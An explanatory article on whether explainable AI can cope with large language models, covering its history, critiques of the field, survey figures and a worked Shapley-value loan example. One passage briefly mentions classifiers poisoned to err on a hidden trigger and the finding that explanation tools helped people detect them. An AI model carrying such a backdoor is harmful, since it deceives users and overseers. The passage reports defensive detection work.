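# Is explainable AI doomed? Its prospects in the age of large language models

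## What explainable AI set out to do and what language models changed

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on methods that let people understand why an AI system produced an output. Its best-known methods date from around 2016, when the systems it studied were mostly classifiers, which sort things into categories, such as whether a scan shows a collapsed lung or whether a loan application passes. Many people now use AI through chatbots instead, which run on large language models. A large language model is a neural network that developers train on vast amounts of text and that writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Researchers disagree about whether XAI can help people understand why chatbots produce their outputs, and some critics think it never achieved this for classifiers.

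### One refused loan

Researchers in the field use the word "explanation" in several ways. A workable definition from philosophy is that an explanation is an answer to a why-question. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) adopts this definition based on a survey of over 250 social science publications, and adds that people ask why one thing happened rather than another. Miller's example is an imaginary system that sorts pictures of arthropods. Someone who asks why it labelled a picture a spider rather than a beetle wants to hear that the animal has eight legs instead of six. If the same person asks why it didn't choose octopus, the right answer is that the system only sorts arthropods, since an octopus also has eight legs. People also expect an explainer to pick one or two causes out of many, with the listener's beliefs in mind.

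A good explanation depends on who is asking. Suppose a bank uses a model to screen loan applications and refuses one. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give an example of an answer the applicant could use: the bank refused the loan because the applicant earns £30,000 a year, and would have approved it at £45,000. They call this a counterfactual explanation. It can help the applicant understand the decision, contest it, or get a different one next time, and the bank can give it without describing how the model works internally. They caution that the smallest change that would reverse a decision is not always the most useful one to know, because it may involve something the applicant cannot change.

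The £45,000 figure is of little use to the bank's engineer. *Explain to Question not to Justify* (Biecek and Samek, 2024) describes an audience of specialists who train, audit and repair models and want to find the cases where a model goes wrong. The engineer might ask why the model scored this applicant below others who look just as likely to repay. The answer can be long and technical, provided it is accurate.

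A regulator cares about the pattern across all applicants. Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, use a simulation to show how belonging to a minority could lower a person's chance of a loan without anyone intending it. They generated artificial groups of 500 white and non-white borrowers and gave every borrower the same 95% chance of repaying. Their cautious lender approved an applicant only if the low end of the model's 95% confidence interval was above 90%. Where non-white borrowers made up less than 30% of the population, the model had too few examples of them to produce a narrow enough interval, and the lender rejected them. A letter to one of these applicants about income would not reveal this pattern.

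### How the field took shape

Early AI systems reasoned by applying logical rules to symbols that people could more or less read, and they could print a trace of their steps. Gunning and Aha recall in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that even those traces fell short of what users needed, because summarizing a system's inner workings does not sufficiently explain it. Machine learning then produced systems that worked far better but that nobody could read in this way.

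In August 2016 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, invited proposals to deal with the problem. The call, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), described its target as an end user who depends on an AI system's decisions, such as an intelligence analyst who needs to know why an algorithm has flagged some activity for investigation. *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021) records that the programme started in May 2017, with eleven teams building systems and another studying the psychology of explanation, and closed in 2021. The teams worked on two kinds of problem, classifying events in large collections of mixed media and learning how a simulated autonomous system should act. The programme aimed to do much more than explain single decisions. Users were supposed to learn why the system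 did what it did and not something else, when it would fail, and when to trust it.

European data-protection law provided another motive for explainable AI. The European Parliament adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016. Goodman and Flaxman read it as creating a "right to explanation", because it requires companies that profile people to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". Wachter and colleagues replied that the GDPR contains no legally binding right of that kind. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled for a customer whom an Austrian mobile operator had turned down after an automated credit check. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer has a right to an explanation good enough to understand and challenge the decision.

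### Two distinctions

DARPA suggested three strategies to the teams, and the distinction between two of them still divides the field. One was to build interpretable models, which are designed so that people can follow their decision logic directly, as with a short list of if-then rules for granting loans. Another, which DARPA called model induction, leaves the original model alone. A separate method feeds it many inputs, records the outputs, and fits a simpler proxy model that imitates it, and people read the proxy instead. This is a post-hoc explanation, an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after training. The third strategy, "deep explanation", meant altering neural networks so that they would learn features people can understand. DARPA wanted all three, partly because it saw a tension between accuracy and explainability, in that the most accurate models were the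 hardest to explain. In practice post-hoc methods took over, and Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, complain that interpretable models became something of an afterthought.

The line between the two is less sharp than the definitions suggest. Biecek and Samek point out that linear models and decision trees, the usual examples of interpretable models, become hard to analyse with as few as ten parameters, while models used in practice often have hundreds or thousands of variables. A model can also be easy to read and still be unfair, such as a rule that refuses everyone from a certain postcode.

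The other distinction is between faithful and plausible explanations. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model actually computed, and plausible to the degree that it convinces a reader. *Making Sense of the Unsensible* (Herrera, 2025) separates the two because language models can produce plausible explanations that are not faithful. In the loan example, if the model refused the applicant mainly because of a postcode but the bank's letter cites income, the letter is plausible but unfaithful, and the applicant may spend years raising their income and still be refused. A printout of every multiplication the model performed would be faithful but useless to the applicant.

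### What changed with language models

In February 2023, a high-school student asked a relative, the XAI researcher Upol Ehsan, whether ChatGPT could help with homework. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2024) describes how Ehsan tested ChatGPT by asking it to summarize an academic paper Ehsan had co-written. The summary was fluent, but ChatGPT had invented the author names and publication details. It also gave the paper's framework three dimensions instead of two, an error plausible enough that Ehsan nearly missed it. Even with knowledge of the paper and of XAI methods, Ehsan could not find out why ChatGPT had written what it did or which parts to believe.

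One change since DARPA's call is that the output is now open-ended text. A loan model outputs only yes or no, so "why no?" means "why no rather than yes?", and a counterfactual explanation has a definite target. A chatbot's answer consists of hundreds of tokens, and the model produces a new probability distribution for each one. A method can report what raised the probability of one token, but the student wants to know why the summary contains a false claim. That claim may be a dozen words long, and the model could have phrased it in many other ways.

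The change people mention most is size. Ehsan and Riedl speak of hundreds of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, all acting together on every word. They also stress access. The companies behind the best-known chatbots run them on their own servers and let outsiders send text in and get text back, so outside researchers often cannot inspect the network at all. Ehsan and Riedl think publishing the parameters would not be enough, because the raw values mean nothing to most people. They ask how it would have helped the student to learn what makes neuron number 2142 activate. That is a fair question about the student, but it has less force for an engineer, who might be able to use the information to repair something.

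The users are different too. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) specified a user who is an expert in the problem at hand but not in AI, and who could therefore notice when a recommendation looked odd. Students who ask for a summary of something they have not read lack the knowledge to notice this.

Finally, language models produce explanations of their own. A chatbot asked why it gave an answer will immediately offer fluent reasons, which researchers call a self-explanation. Herrera notes that in older work on tables and images, the main task was to turn scores and categories into a rationale people could understand. A language model writes that rationale itself. But it generates the explanation the same way it generated the answer, and nothing in that process ensures that the explanation is faithful to what the model computed. The difficulty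 has therefore shifted from producing an explanation to telling whether it is faithful.

### Four meanings of "doomed"

In light of these changes, Ehsan and Riedl asked whether explainable AI, "a research area in flux and its infancy", is "doomed to fail". They answered no, provided that researchers look beyond the model to the people who use it. Afroogh and colleagues collect harsher verdicts from the literature, including that the field is "in trouble", that it rests on a myth, and that it is already "dead". Someone who calls the field doomed may mean that explaining these models is impossible, that the explanations are useless, that nobody needs them, or that other fields have absorbed the work.

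The case that explainable AI is *impossible* rests on what Afroogh and colleagues call the deep-superficial paradox. An account that follows the model's real computation is too complicated for most people, and an account simple enough for them omits or distorts what the model does. Their definitions already assume part of this. They reason that if a proxy matched the original completely, people would already understand the original and it would not be a black box, so the proxy for a true black box must be unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. That may hold for a proxy for the whole model, but the bank's statement about £45,000 reproduces almost nothing of the model and is still correct about its behaviour if the model approves the loan when run again with that income. For language models, the claim of impossibility would gain support if one method after another lost faithfulness as its results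 became readable. Evidence against it would be an explanation that a reader can follow and that correctly predicts how the answer changes when researchers alter the part of the input or network it picks out. A few solid cases would refute the claim that no such explanation exists, but they would not show how many of a chatbot's answers anyone could explain that way.

Only experiments with people can settle whether explanations are useless. They should compare people who have an AI's answers with explanations to people who have the same answers without them, and measure appropriate reliance, which means accepting the AI's answer when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Satisfaction is a poor substitute, since Afroogh and colleagues cite research in which people trusted empty placebo explanations about as much as genuine ones. They also cite a study of 457 clinicians in which a biased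 AI with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations did not prevent that drop, but finding out whether they made it worse would take a comparison with the same biased AI without explanations. Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides on the DARPA programme, gives more favourable results from user studies with 12,700 participants, in which explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong. However, they improved performance only on tasks hard enough for people to need the help, and the effort of interpreting them could get in the way. If that pattern holds for chatbots, explanations are of some use, but if they mostly make people accept wrong answers more readily, they are harmful.

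Those who think explanation *unnecessary* would rely on testing instead. Afroogh and colleagues compare AI to the painkiller acetaminophen, which doctors have given safely for decades on the strength of clinical trials although nobody fully understands how it works. They want communities of experts to verify and certify AI systems in the same way, and they say that a system that was right in every case would need no explanation. The loan example is a problem for this view, because a model could predict repayment perfectly while relying on race or a stand-in for it, and its average accuracy wouldn't help a refused applicant contest the decision. The view would be strongest in fields where errors soon come to light and tests catch nearly all the failures that explanations catch. Turek describes a possible example of failures that tests miss and explanations expose, in classifiers that an attacker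 has poisoned so that they err only when a hidden trigger appears in the input. As of September 2020, a person with an explanation tool identified such classifiers better than the automated systems of the time did alone. That comparison involved classifiers rather than language models, however, and the automated systems are now six years old.

The claim that the field has been *absorbed* is the mildest of the four and the hardest to test, because it is partly about names. Biecek and Samek already see two cultures, one serving developers who want to find a model's faults and the other customers, patients and citizens. The developers' half could continue as mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network by its internal parts and how they work together, and the citizens' half as law or interface design. Afroogh and colleagues want to move past XAI but keep technical analysis of models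 in their programme, which is consistent because they define the XAI they reject narrowly, as post-hoc explanation meant to win end users' trust. Absorption would be the right description if researchers working under the new names answer the same why-questions for the same people. If they answer engineers' questions but give loan applicants only fluent explanations that nobody has checked, part of the original task has been dropped.

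## Whether the field is young or stuck

Ehsan and Riedl described explainable AI as in its infancy. More than ten years have passed since DARPA's call for proposals, a long time in machine learning, but age alone does not show that a field is stuck. Young and stuck fields both lack agreed definitions, but results accumulate only in young ones, where researchers can compare a new method with an old one, agree on which is better, and build on it.

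### Four problems

*XAI is in trouble* (Weber, Johs and colleagues, 2024) describes four problems in the field. Researchers disagree about what XAI covers and lack precise, widely accepted definitions. The reasons they give for doing the research are also problematic, and their evaluations are limited and inconsistent.

Afroogh and colleagues give examples of the confusion over terms. Some authors use "explainability" and "interpretability" as synonyms, others distinguish them, and a few write of "interpretable explanations" or "explainable interpretations". Projects under the same name also have different aims, such as winning users' trust, helping developers find bugs or satisfying regulators. These different aims do little harm if researchers make clear whom each project serves, because the applicant, the engineer and the regulator in the loan example need different explanations.

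The problem with motives is more serious. In 2023 Suraj Srinivas helped organise a workshop on applications of XAI at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* (2026), he recalls that authors often justified their work by its value in high-stakes settings or for user trust, but seldom demonstrated either. The organisers had asked for applications but received few. One of those few used XAI to improve the manufacture of solar cells.

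Weber and colleagues trace the four problems to a lack of scientific rigour and the difficulties of working across disciplines. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) recounts a small survey from 2017 that fits this diagnosis. Of the 23 papers it examined from a workshop on explainable AI, four cited relevant social science, one built a model on it, and none included empirical testing.

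Other critics have said much the same. Haufe and colleagues (2024), in *Position: XAI Needs Formal Notions of Explanation Correctness*, want researchers to define a problem formally before they design a method for it. The blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* mentions "dozens of position papers" on what the field is missing, many too vague for anyone to tell when the problem has been fixed. When critics repeat a complaint for years and practice doesn't change, the field looks more stuck than young. To find out whether practice has changed, someone has to count how often researchers do what the critics recommend.

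### What 617 papers set out to do

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed count in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*. They took papers from six meetings of the three main machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, held between 2023 and early 2025, and searched the abstracts for words such as "explainable" and "interpretability". A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then picked out the 617 papers that were mainly about explainability and answered 20 true-or-false questions about each one, such as whether its authors claimed to have run a study with real users.

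On average across the six meetings, 77% of the papers proposed a new method as their main contribution. Only 11% formally defined explainability or interpretability, and 11% reported a user study, while 56% tested faithfulness.

To check the language model, the researchers answered 25 randomly chosen paper-question pairs themselves and agreed with it on 22 (88%). That is a small sample, roughly one pair per question, so the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. The 77% figure would still be high after allowing for errors of that size. The 11% figures are less reliable, because a model that wrongly answered "true" for one paper in nine would produce 11% even if no paper contained a user study. The model also recorded only what authors claimed, so a poor test of faithfulness counted as much as a good one.

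Some of the answers suggest that the field is not stuck. About 74% of the papers compared their work with existing methods, and 76% claimed an experiment with some practical benefit, such as finding a bug or improving a model. But the comparisons use different measures. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that researchers have devised several tests of faithfulness for the same kind of explanation, and that a method can pass one and fail another. Two papers can therefore each report an improvement without anyone knowing which method is better.

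### What users of the methods report

The researchers also surveyed 43 people who had worked with explanations. They excluded nine who had used only interpretable models and so had no experience of post-hoc methods, leaving 34. Of these, 15 (44.1%) said the explanations had helped significantly, 11 (32.4%) said moderately, and one said not at all. But 15 of the 34 said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality.

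At least seven of the 34 respondents must belong to both groups, since 26 reported significant or moderate help and 15 were unable to check quality. Five respondents had not evaluated whether their explanations were correct, but assumed so because the explanations matched their expectations. An explanation that confirms what its reader already believes can feel helpful whether or not it is faithful, so these reports of help are weak evidence that the methods work.

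The choice of method was haphazard too. The 34 respondents named 40 methods between them. More than half had picked theirs partly because it was easy to implement or well documented, and fewer than a third because rigorous research supported it. If the field's results were accumulating, users would probably settle on a few methods that had beaten the others, though some of the variety may reflect differences between tasks.

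These percentages can't be generalized to all practitioners. With only 34 respondents, each person shifts a result by about three percentage points. About 70% of them worked in universities, and people who liked XAI may have been more willing to answer. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge this last bias, and add that earlier research found practitioners enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. The survey is better evidence about the missing checks than about the benefits, because people who like a method have little reason to exaggerate how hard it is to check.

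### Whether explanations have become deeper

A field can progress without shared definitions if its products improve. Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating machine-generated explanations*, tried to measure such improvement with a seven-level scale developed in discussions with the teams in DARPA's programme. At level 1 a system shows only what it looked at, for instance by colouring part of a picture. Levels 2 and 3 add examples of its successes and failures. At level 4 it gives its decision rules, and at level 5 it diagnoses its mistakes. At level 6 people can explore how a different input would change the output, and at level 7 they can also give feedback that improves the system.

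From 165 reports, the reviewers selected 33 that showed real machine-generated explanations, covering 34 systems. In their conclusion, they count 11 systems at the top two levels, but their individual scores show 14, with 12 at level 6 and two at level 7. Nine systems were at level 1.

Afroogh and colleagues cite this review as proof that most XAI systems give shallow explanations. Most of the 34 systems did fall below level 6, but the reviewers concluded that "progress is being made". Early in DARPA's programme, five of its 11 systems offered nothing above level 1, compared with nine of the 34. This is only weak evidence of improvement, because the literature search that produced the 34 also found papers from before the programme began, so the two groups can't be treated as before and after.

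The scale's upper levels are also easy to reach. One system earned level 6 for telling loan applicants that they would have succeeded with an income of $45,000 instead of $30,000. That is useful, but it doesn't let applicants explore anything. The scores describe the kind of explanation a system offers, not whether it helps anyone understand the system better. Researchers have to test explanations on people to learn that, and only 11 of the original 165 reports described such an experiment.

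### How often researchers test explanations on people

Suh and colleagues produced the lowest estimate. With a professional librarian, they found 18,254 XAI papers in the research database Scopus. They searched the titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human feedback", then read the 253 papers that matched. In 128 of those, or 0.7% of the original 18,254, the researchers had tested their method on people.

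This figure is best read as a minimum. The search terms did not include "user study", a common name for this kind of test, and the search would miss any experiment not mentioned in the abstract. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, analysed 607 XAI papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues found. Researchers who looked more closely at smaller collections found that a higher share of papers included tests on people. The share was 7% of the reports that Hoffman and colleagues started from and 11% at the three machine learning conferences. When Moshkovitz and colleagues repeated their analysis on papers from two 2025 conferences, they found 19% at CVPR (computer vision) and 20% at ACL (language processing). An earlier review of 300 papers from leading conferences, which Suh and colleagues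 cite, found one in five. These figures suggest that most XAI papers contain no test on people, but that "fewer than 1%" is too low an estimate of those that do.

The number of such tests has grown quickly, as it should in a young field. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) counted six papers with XAI user studies in 2018, 19 in 2019, 46 in 2020 and 84 in 2021, with another 60 by July 2022. There are now enough studies to review the evidence on one family of methods, saliency maps, which colour the parts of an image that mattered most to a classifier. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) gathered 68 user studies of these maps from 52 publications, most of which appeared after 2020.

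However, many of the studies are hard to build on. Pičulin and colleagues report that most of the ones they examined fell short on basics such as reproducibility, comparison with a baseline, or the use of empty placebo explanations. Without a baseline, a study cannot show that the explanations made any difference. Suh and colleagues found that 13 of their 128 papers did not state how many people took part. Many others tested only whether a method seemed explainable or was better than an obviously flawed alternative, so adding more studies of that kind gives readers little new information.

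### Whether methods can come before theory

Moshkovitz and colleagues blame the field's order of work, in which methods come first and definitions and evaluation come later, if at all. They want foundations to take priority without halting work on methods, and they offer a checklist for future papers.

One objection is that in machine learning, working methods have often come before theory. Researchers found neural network designs that worked long before anyone could explain why, and the theory is still incomplete. On this view, XAI needs more time and experiments, and the definitions will follow. It would also be a mistake to build theory around today's methods if many of them turn out to be worthless.

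The authors answer that deep learning had a clear signal of progress. Srinivas cites ImageNet, a contest in classifying images. Researchers agreed that a better score meant better computer vision, so they could discard weak ideas without a theory. XAI has no equivalent. Asked whether the field has made meaningful progress, Srinivas, a leading critic, is unsure, but describes some of its troubles as "growing pains of a nascent field" and so has not ruled out that they are due to its youth.

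The answer is persuasive, but it proves less than the authors want. It shows that XAI needs a way to measure success, but a good measure doesn't require a formal definition of explanation. ImageNet measured progress in computer vision without defining what it is to see. A single contest like ImageNet's may also not suit XAI, because a method that helps an engineer find faults could be useless to a loan applicant. Separate measures for each audience and task would let researchers build on earlier results within each task, even if the measures never combined into one score.

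Research on counterfactual explanations has progressed, with each step addressing a known fault in the one before. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues set a precise goal, which was to find the smallest change that would reverse a decision. They already saw that the person might be unable to make that change. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite later work on this weakness, in which Ustun and co-workers (2019) studied changes that are feasible for the applicant and Mothilal and co-workers (2020) offered several different changes to choose from. Anyone can check the results by running the model again. "Stuck" is a better description of areas where researchers have not agreed on what they are looking for. For example, methods that explain a model through "concepts" have no accepted definition of a concept.

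### Where the work has moved

The loudest complaints about XAI concern methods from its first years, and many researchers have since moved on to other topics. The largest topic among the 617 papers, at 31%, was concept-based explanation, which describes what a network has learned using concepts people recognise, such as stripes or a wheel. It includes work on sparse autoencoders, additional networks that split a model's internal activity into many simpler parts. Mechanistic interpretability came next at 19%, then feature attribution at 18%. Feature attribution scores each part of an input by its effect on the output. Saliency maps are one example. The topics overlap, and many papers on sparse autoencoders probably also count as mechanistic interpretability.

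Moshkovitz and colleagues give the results for individual conferences in an appendix, which shows how the shares changed from year to year.

| Share of XAI papers | NeurIPS, 2023 to 2024 | ICML, 2023 to 2024 | ICLR, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly on mechanistic interpretability | 18% to 23% | 8% to 17% | 20% to 30% |
| Mainly on concept-based explanation | 32% to 33% | 34% to 26% | 28% to 34% |
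| Mainly on feature attribution | 18% to 11% | 24% to 25% | 15% to 15% |
| With a formal definition | 7% to 7% | 16% to 10% | 14% to 11% |
| With a user study | 11% to 11% | 11% to 9% | 11% to 11% |

Mechanistic interpretability became more common at all three conferences. Feature attribution declined only at NeurIPS, so the newer work seems to have added to the older work more than it replaced it. This growth in a new direction counts against the idea that XAI is dying out. Papers with a formal definition or a user study should become more common as a field matures. They did not at any of the three conferences, but one year is too short to establish a trend.

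Interpretable models, which Afroogh and colleagues complain are neglected, may also be getting more attention. The language model classed half of the 617 papers as mainly about models that are interpretable by design, and a quarter as mainly about post-hoc explanation. Srinivas and other organisers of the 2023 workshop devoted the 2024 workshop to interpretable models. This work helps little with chatbots so far, because nobody knows how to build a large language model that is interpretable by design, as Moshkovitz and colleagues note.

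Srinivas uses "XAI" to include interpretability research, and on that usage the work has moved within the field rather than into another one. It is less clear that the newer work serves the same people. Moshkovitz and colleagues mainly criticize methods that promise to help someone with a task, and largely exempt research on a model's internals whose goal is scientific understanding. The exemption is fair, but such research can achieve that goal without answering a refused applicant or a student given a false summary.

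People who use explanations have changed their methods less than researchers have. Of the 34 survey respondents, 24 had used feature attribution in the project they described, and ten had used concept-based methods. Eight had used explanations written by a language model, and only four had used mechanistic interpretability.

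## Scoring which parts of the input mattered

Most of the users Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed had relied on feature attribution. Its two best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, date from 2016 and 2017, when the input was usually a table row, a picture or a short text and the output was a category. A chatbot's prompt can be thousands of words long, and the chatbot answers with text rather than a category.

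### LIME and Shapley values

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which explains one prediction at a time. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by deleting random words, and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear formula to the results as a small proxy for the model, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original input. The words with the largest coefficients mattered most. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that LIME adds uncertainty of its own, since a different set of random copies can produce different scores.

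Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In a prompt, the players are the parts of the text. Let v(S) be the model's output when it sees only the parts in the set S. With n parts in total, the score of part i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

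where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of parts in S. The second bracket is the change in output when i joins S. The first is a weight, and its effect is to average that change over every order in which the parts could arrive.

Suppose a bank asks a language model whether to approve or refuse a loan, and the prompt contains three statements about the applicant: they missed two payments last year (A), they have no regular income (B), and they have been a customer for ten years (C). Let v be the probability that the model answers "refuse". It is 0.10 with no statements, 0.30 with A alone, 0.50 with B alone, and 0.10 with C alone. It is 0.90 with A and B, 0.20 with A and C, 0.40 with B and C, and 0.80 with all three. The table shows how much each statement changes v when the statements are added in each of the six possible orders.

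| Order of arrival | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.20 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| A, C, B | 0.20 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| B, A, C | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| B, C, A | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| C, A, B | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| C, B, A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.283 | 0.483 | −0.067 |

The lack of income contributed most to the refusal, the missed payments contributed somewhat less, and the applicant's long history as a customer counted slightly in their favour. The scores sum to 0.70, which equals the rise from 0.10 to 0.80. The formula also gives equal scores to parts that always have the same effect, and zero to a part that never changes anything. These guarantees are the main reason people prefer it to simpler rules. For example, removing each statement in turn from the full prompt gives scores of 0.40, 0.60 and −0.10, which sum to 0.90, more than the actual rise of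 0.70.

### What the scores cost on a long prompt

Three statements have eight combinations, counting the empty one, so the exact calculation takes eight runs of the model. Each extra part doubles the number of runs. Twenty parts need 1,048,576 runs, or about twelve days at one run a second, and a prompt of a thousand tokens needs about 10³⁰¹ runs. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) found that SHAP and LIME were the methods experts used most in their language projects, but it described both as needing too much computation and memory to apply directly to large language models.

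Instead of averaging over every order, programs usually average over a random sample of them. A single order of a thousand tokens takes about a thousand runs of the model, so 100 orders take about 100,000. The error shrinks only with the square root of the number of orders. If a token's effect varies by about 0.05 from one order to the next, 100 orders leave an error of roughly 0.005, which is small enough to find a token with a score of 0.2. But if a thousand scores sum to 0.70, the average score is 0.0007, much smaller than the error. KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that works with any model, chooses its samples more carefully. It favours combinations with very few parts of the input or nearly all of them, where one part's effect is easiest to see, according to *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), which applies Shapley values to models that read both pictures and text.

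Grouping tokens into sentences reduces the computation far more, but a thousand tokens might still make 40 sentences, which have about a trillion combinations. An exact calculation is practical only with a handful of groups. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026), for example, divides an AI agent's instructions into five components and runs all 32 combinations. Grouping also loses detail, since a score for a whole sentence can't show that the word "not" in it had no effect on the model's output.

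*llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) analyses a compromise in which a window slides along the prompt. The program tries every combination of the parts inside the window and always keeps everything outside it. With 20 parts and a window of three, that takes at most 144 runs. In the loan example, a window of two gives A, B and C scores of 0.25, 0.525 and −0.10, which are close to the exact ones but sum to 0.675 instead of 0.70. The approximation can be less accurate when a prompt contains the same information twice. If the missed payments appear in both the first paragraph and the ninth, the window never removes both mentions together, and each may get a score near zero because the other is still there.

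Other methods need fewer runs of the model because they assume that few parts of the input matter. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) explains a model's answer based on a 98-sentence text with only 32 runs. The method deletes random sets of sentences, records how the probability of the original answer changes, and fits a linear formula that sets most sentences' weights to zero. This worked in the paper's tests because a statement in the answer usually depended on only a few sentences.

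A linear formula misses cases where parts work together. In the loan example, A raises the probability of refusal by 0.20 on its own and B by 0.40, but together they raise it by 0.80. A single score for each statement doesn't show the extra 0.20. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) looks for such interactions in inputs of up to several hundred parts. An earlier method needed about 20,000 runs to find interactions among 100 parts, and ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many. It reproduced the models' outputs about 20% more faithfully than methods with one score per part. The paper also cites a finding that predictions based on SHAP scores were worse than guessing the model's average output every time. That test somewhat disadvantages SHAP, because it deletes about half the text at random, while the Shapley formula gives most weight to combinations where nearly all the parts are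 present or nearly all are absent.

Unlike loan classifiers, chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, which complicates the scoring. Each combination of statements appears several times in the Shapley formula, with plus and minus signs that should cancel. If the model answers differently each time, the terms don't cancel and the scores no longer sum to the total. Naudot and colleagues restore the sum by storing one answer for each combination and reusing it, but they note that this makes the model look less random than it is. The ranking of the parts may be stable despite the noise. *Shapley in Context* (2026) scored financial text through a commercial model's interface and found that the order was very stable where the scores were well apart and changed slightly where they were close.

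### Problems that more computing power would not solve

Deleting words can leave text unlike anything in the model's training data. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that a model's behaviour on such fragments may not reflect how it handled the full sentence. Removing whole statements, as in the loan example, keeps the grammar intact, but the model must still judge the applicant from almost no information. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes training models on text with gaps so that they learn to handle missing words. This is a sound solution for companies that train models, but it doesn't help an outsider explain an existing chatbot.

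Researchers also have to choose what to measure. In the loan example they can use the probability of "refuse", but a paragraph of advice has no such obvious number. ContextCite, by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, uses the probability that the model would write the same words again, which falls even if the model would now make the same point in other words. Naudot and colleagues turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure how much those numbers change when parts of the prompt are missing. The change could be small even between a letter approving a loan and one refusing it, if the letters are otherwise nearly identical. Each measure answers a slightly different question about why the model wrote what it did. It helps to score the prompt's effect on a single claim in the answer, which ContextCite allows.

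Attribution methods also give conflicting results, and so do the tests used to judge them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, lists some tests that delete the highest-scoring words and check that the output changes, and others that keep only those words and check that it doesn't. Huang and Chan found that a popular version of these tests is unfair. It keeps each word with a probability equal to its score, so giving every word a high score preserves more of the text and makes a method look more faithful. They corrected this and compared methods on two open models, Llama and Mistral. Their own method did well when they removed high-scoring words, but no method was consistently best when they kept only those words.

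The disagreement also appears outside language. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tested SHAP and LIME on tables of numbers by comparing each method's ranking of the variables with the model's actual sensitivity to them. On California house prices, the correlations were 0.63 for SHAP and 0.71 for LIME. On wine quality, where eleven chemical measurements rise and fall together, they were only 0.29 and 0.31. Words in a sentence also depend on each other, which is a reason to expect both methods to do worse on language than on house prices.

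A more basic test is whether an explanation depends on the model at all. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and compared the explanations before and after. An explanation of what the network has learned should change, because the random network has learned nothing. According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), two methods for explaining image classifiers, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, failed this test. Their maps looked convincing but did not depend on the network's weights.

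Later studies make this result look less damning. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods which leave the network's gradients unaltered did give different scores when the weights were randomised. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that whether a method passes depends on the images used. Guided Backpropagation passed on images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. The check remains a useful minimum, but a method can pass it and still give misleading scores.

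### Variables that help without being informative

Some misleading scores come from the data. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) discusses suppressor variables, which improve a prediction although they are unrelated to the thing predicted.

Let y be +1 for borrowers who will repay and −1 for those who won't. The bank can't see y, but it has two measurements, x1 = y + n and x2 = n, where n is noise unrelated to repayment. The model f = x1 − x2 cancels the noise and predicts y perfectly. For a borrower with y = 1 and n = 3, the measurements are x1 = 4 and x2 = 3, and the output is 1. If y and n both average zero, and an absent measurement is replaced by its average, the Shapley scores are 4 for x1 and −3 for x2. A reader would conclude that x2 is strong evidence against this borrower, but x2 alone doesn't help the bank predict who will repay.

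Haufe and colleagues give a medical example. A disease may depend on blood pressure and not on age, but normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model uses age to adjust the blood pressure reading. Age then gets a score, and a doctor may take it for a risk factor. Something similar can happen in text. A film reviewer's remark that they dislike most musicals is not evidence of the quality of the one under review, but a model may use it to interpret the lukewarm praise that follows.

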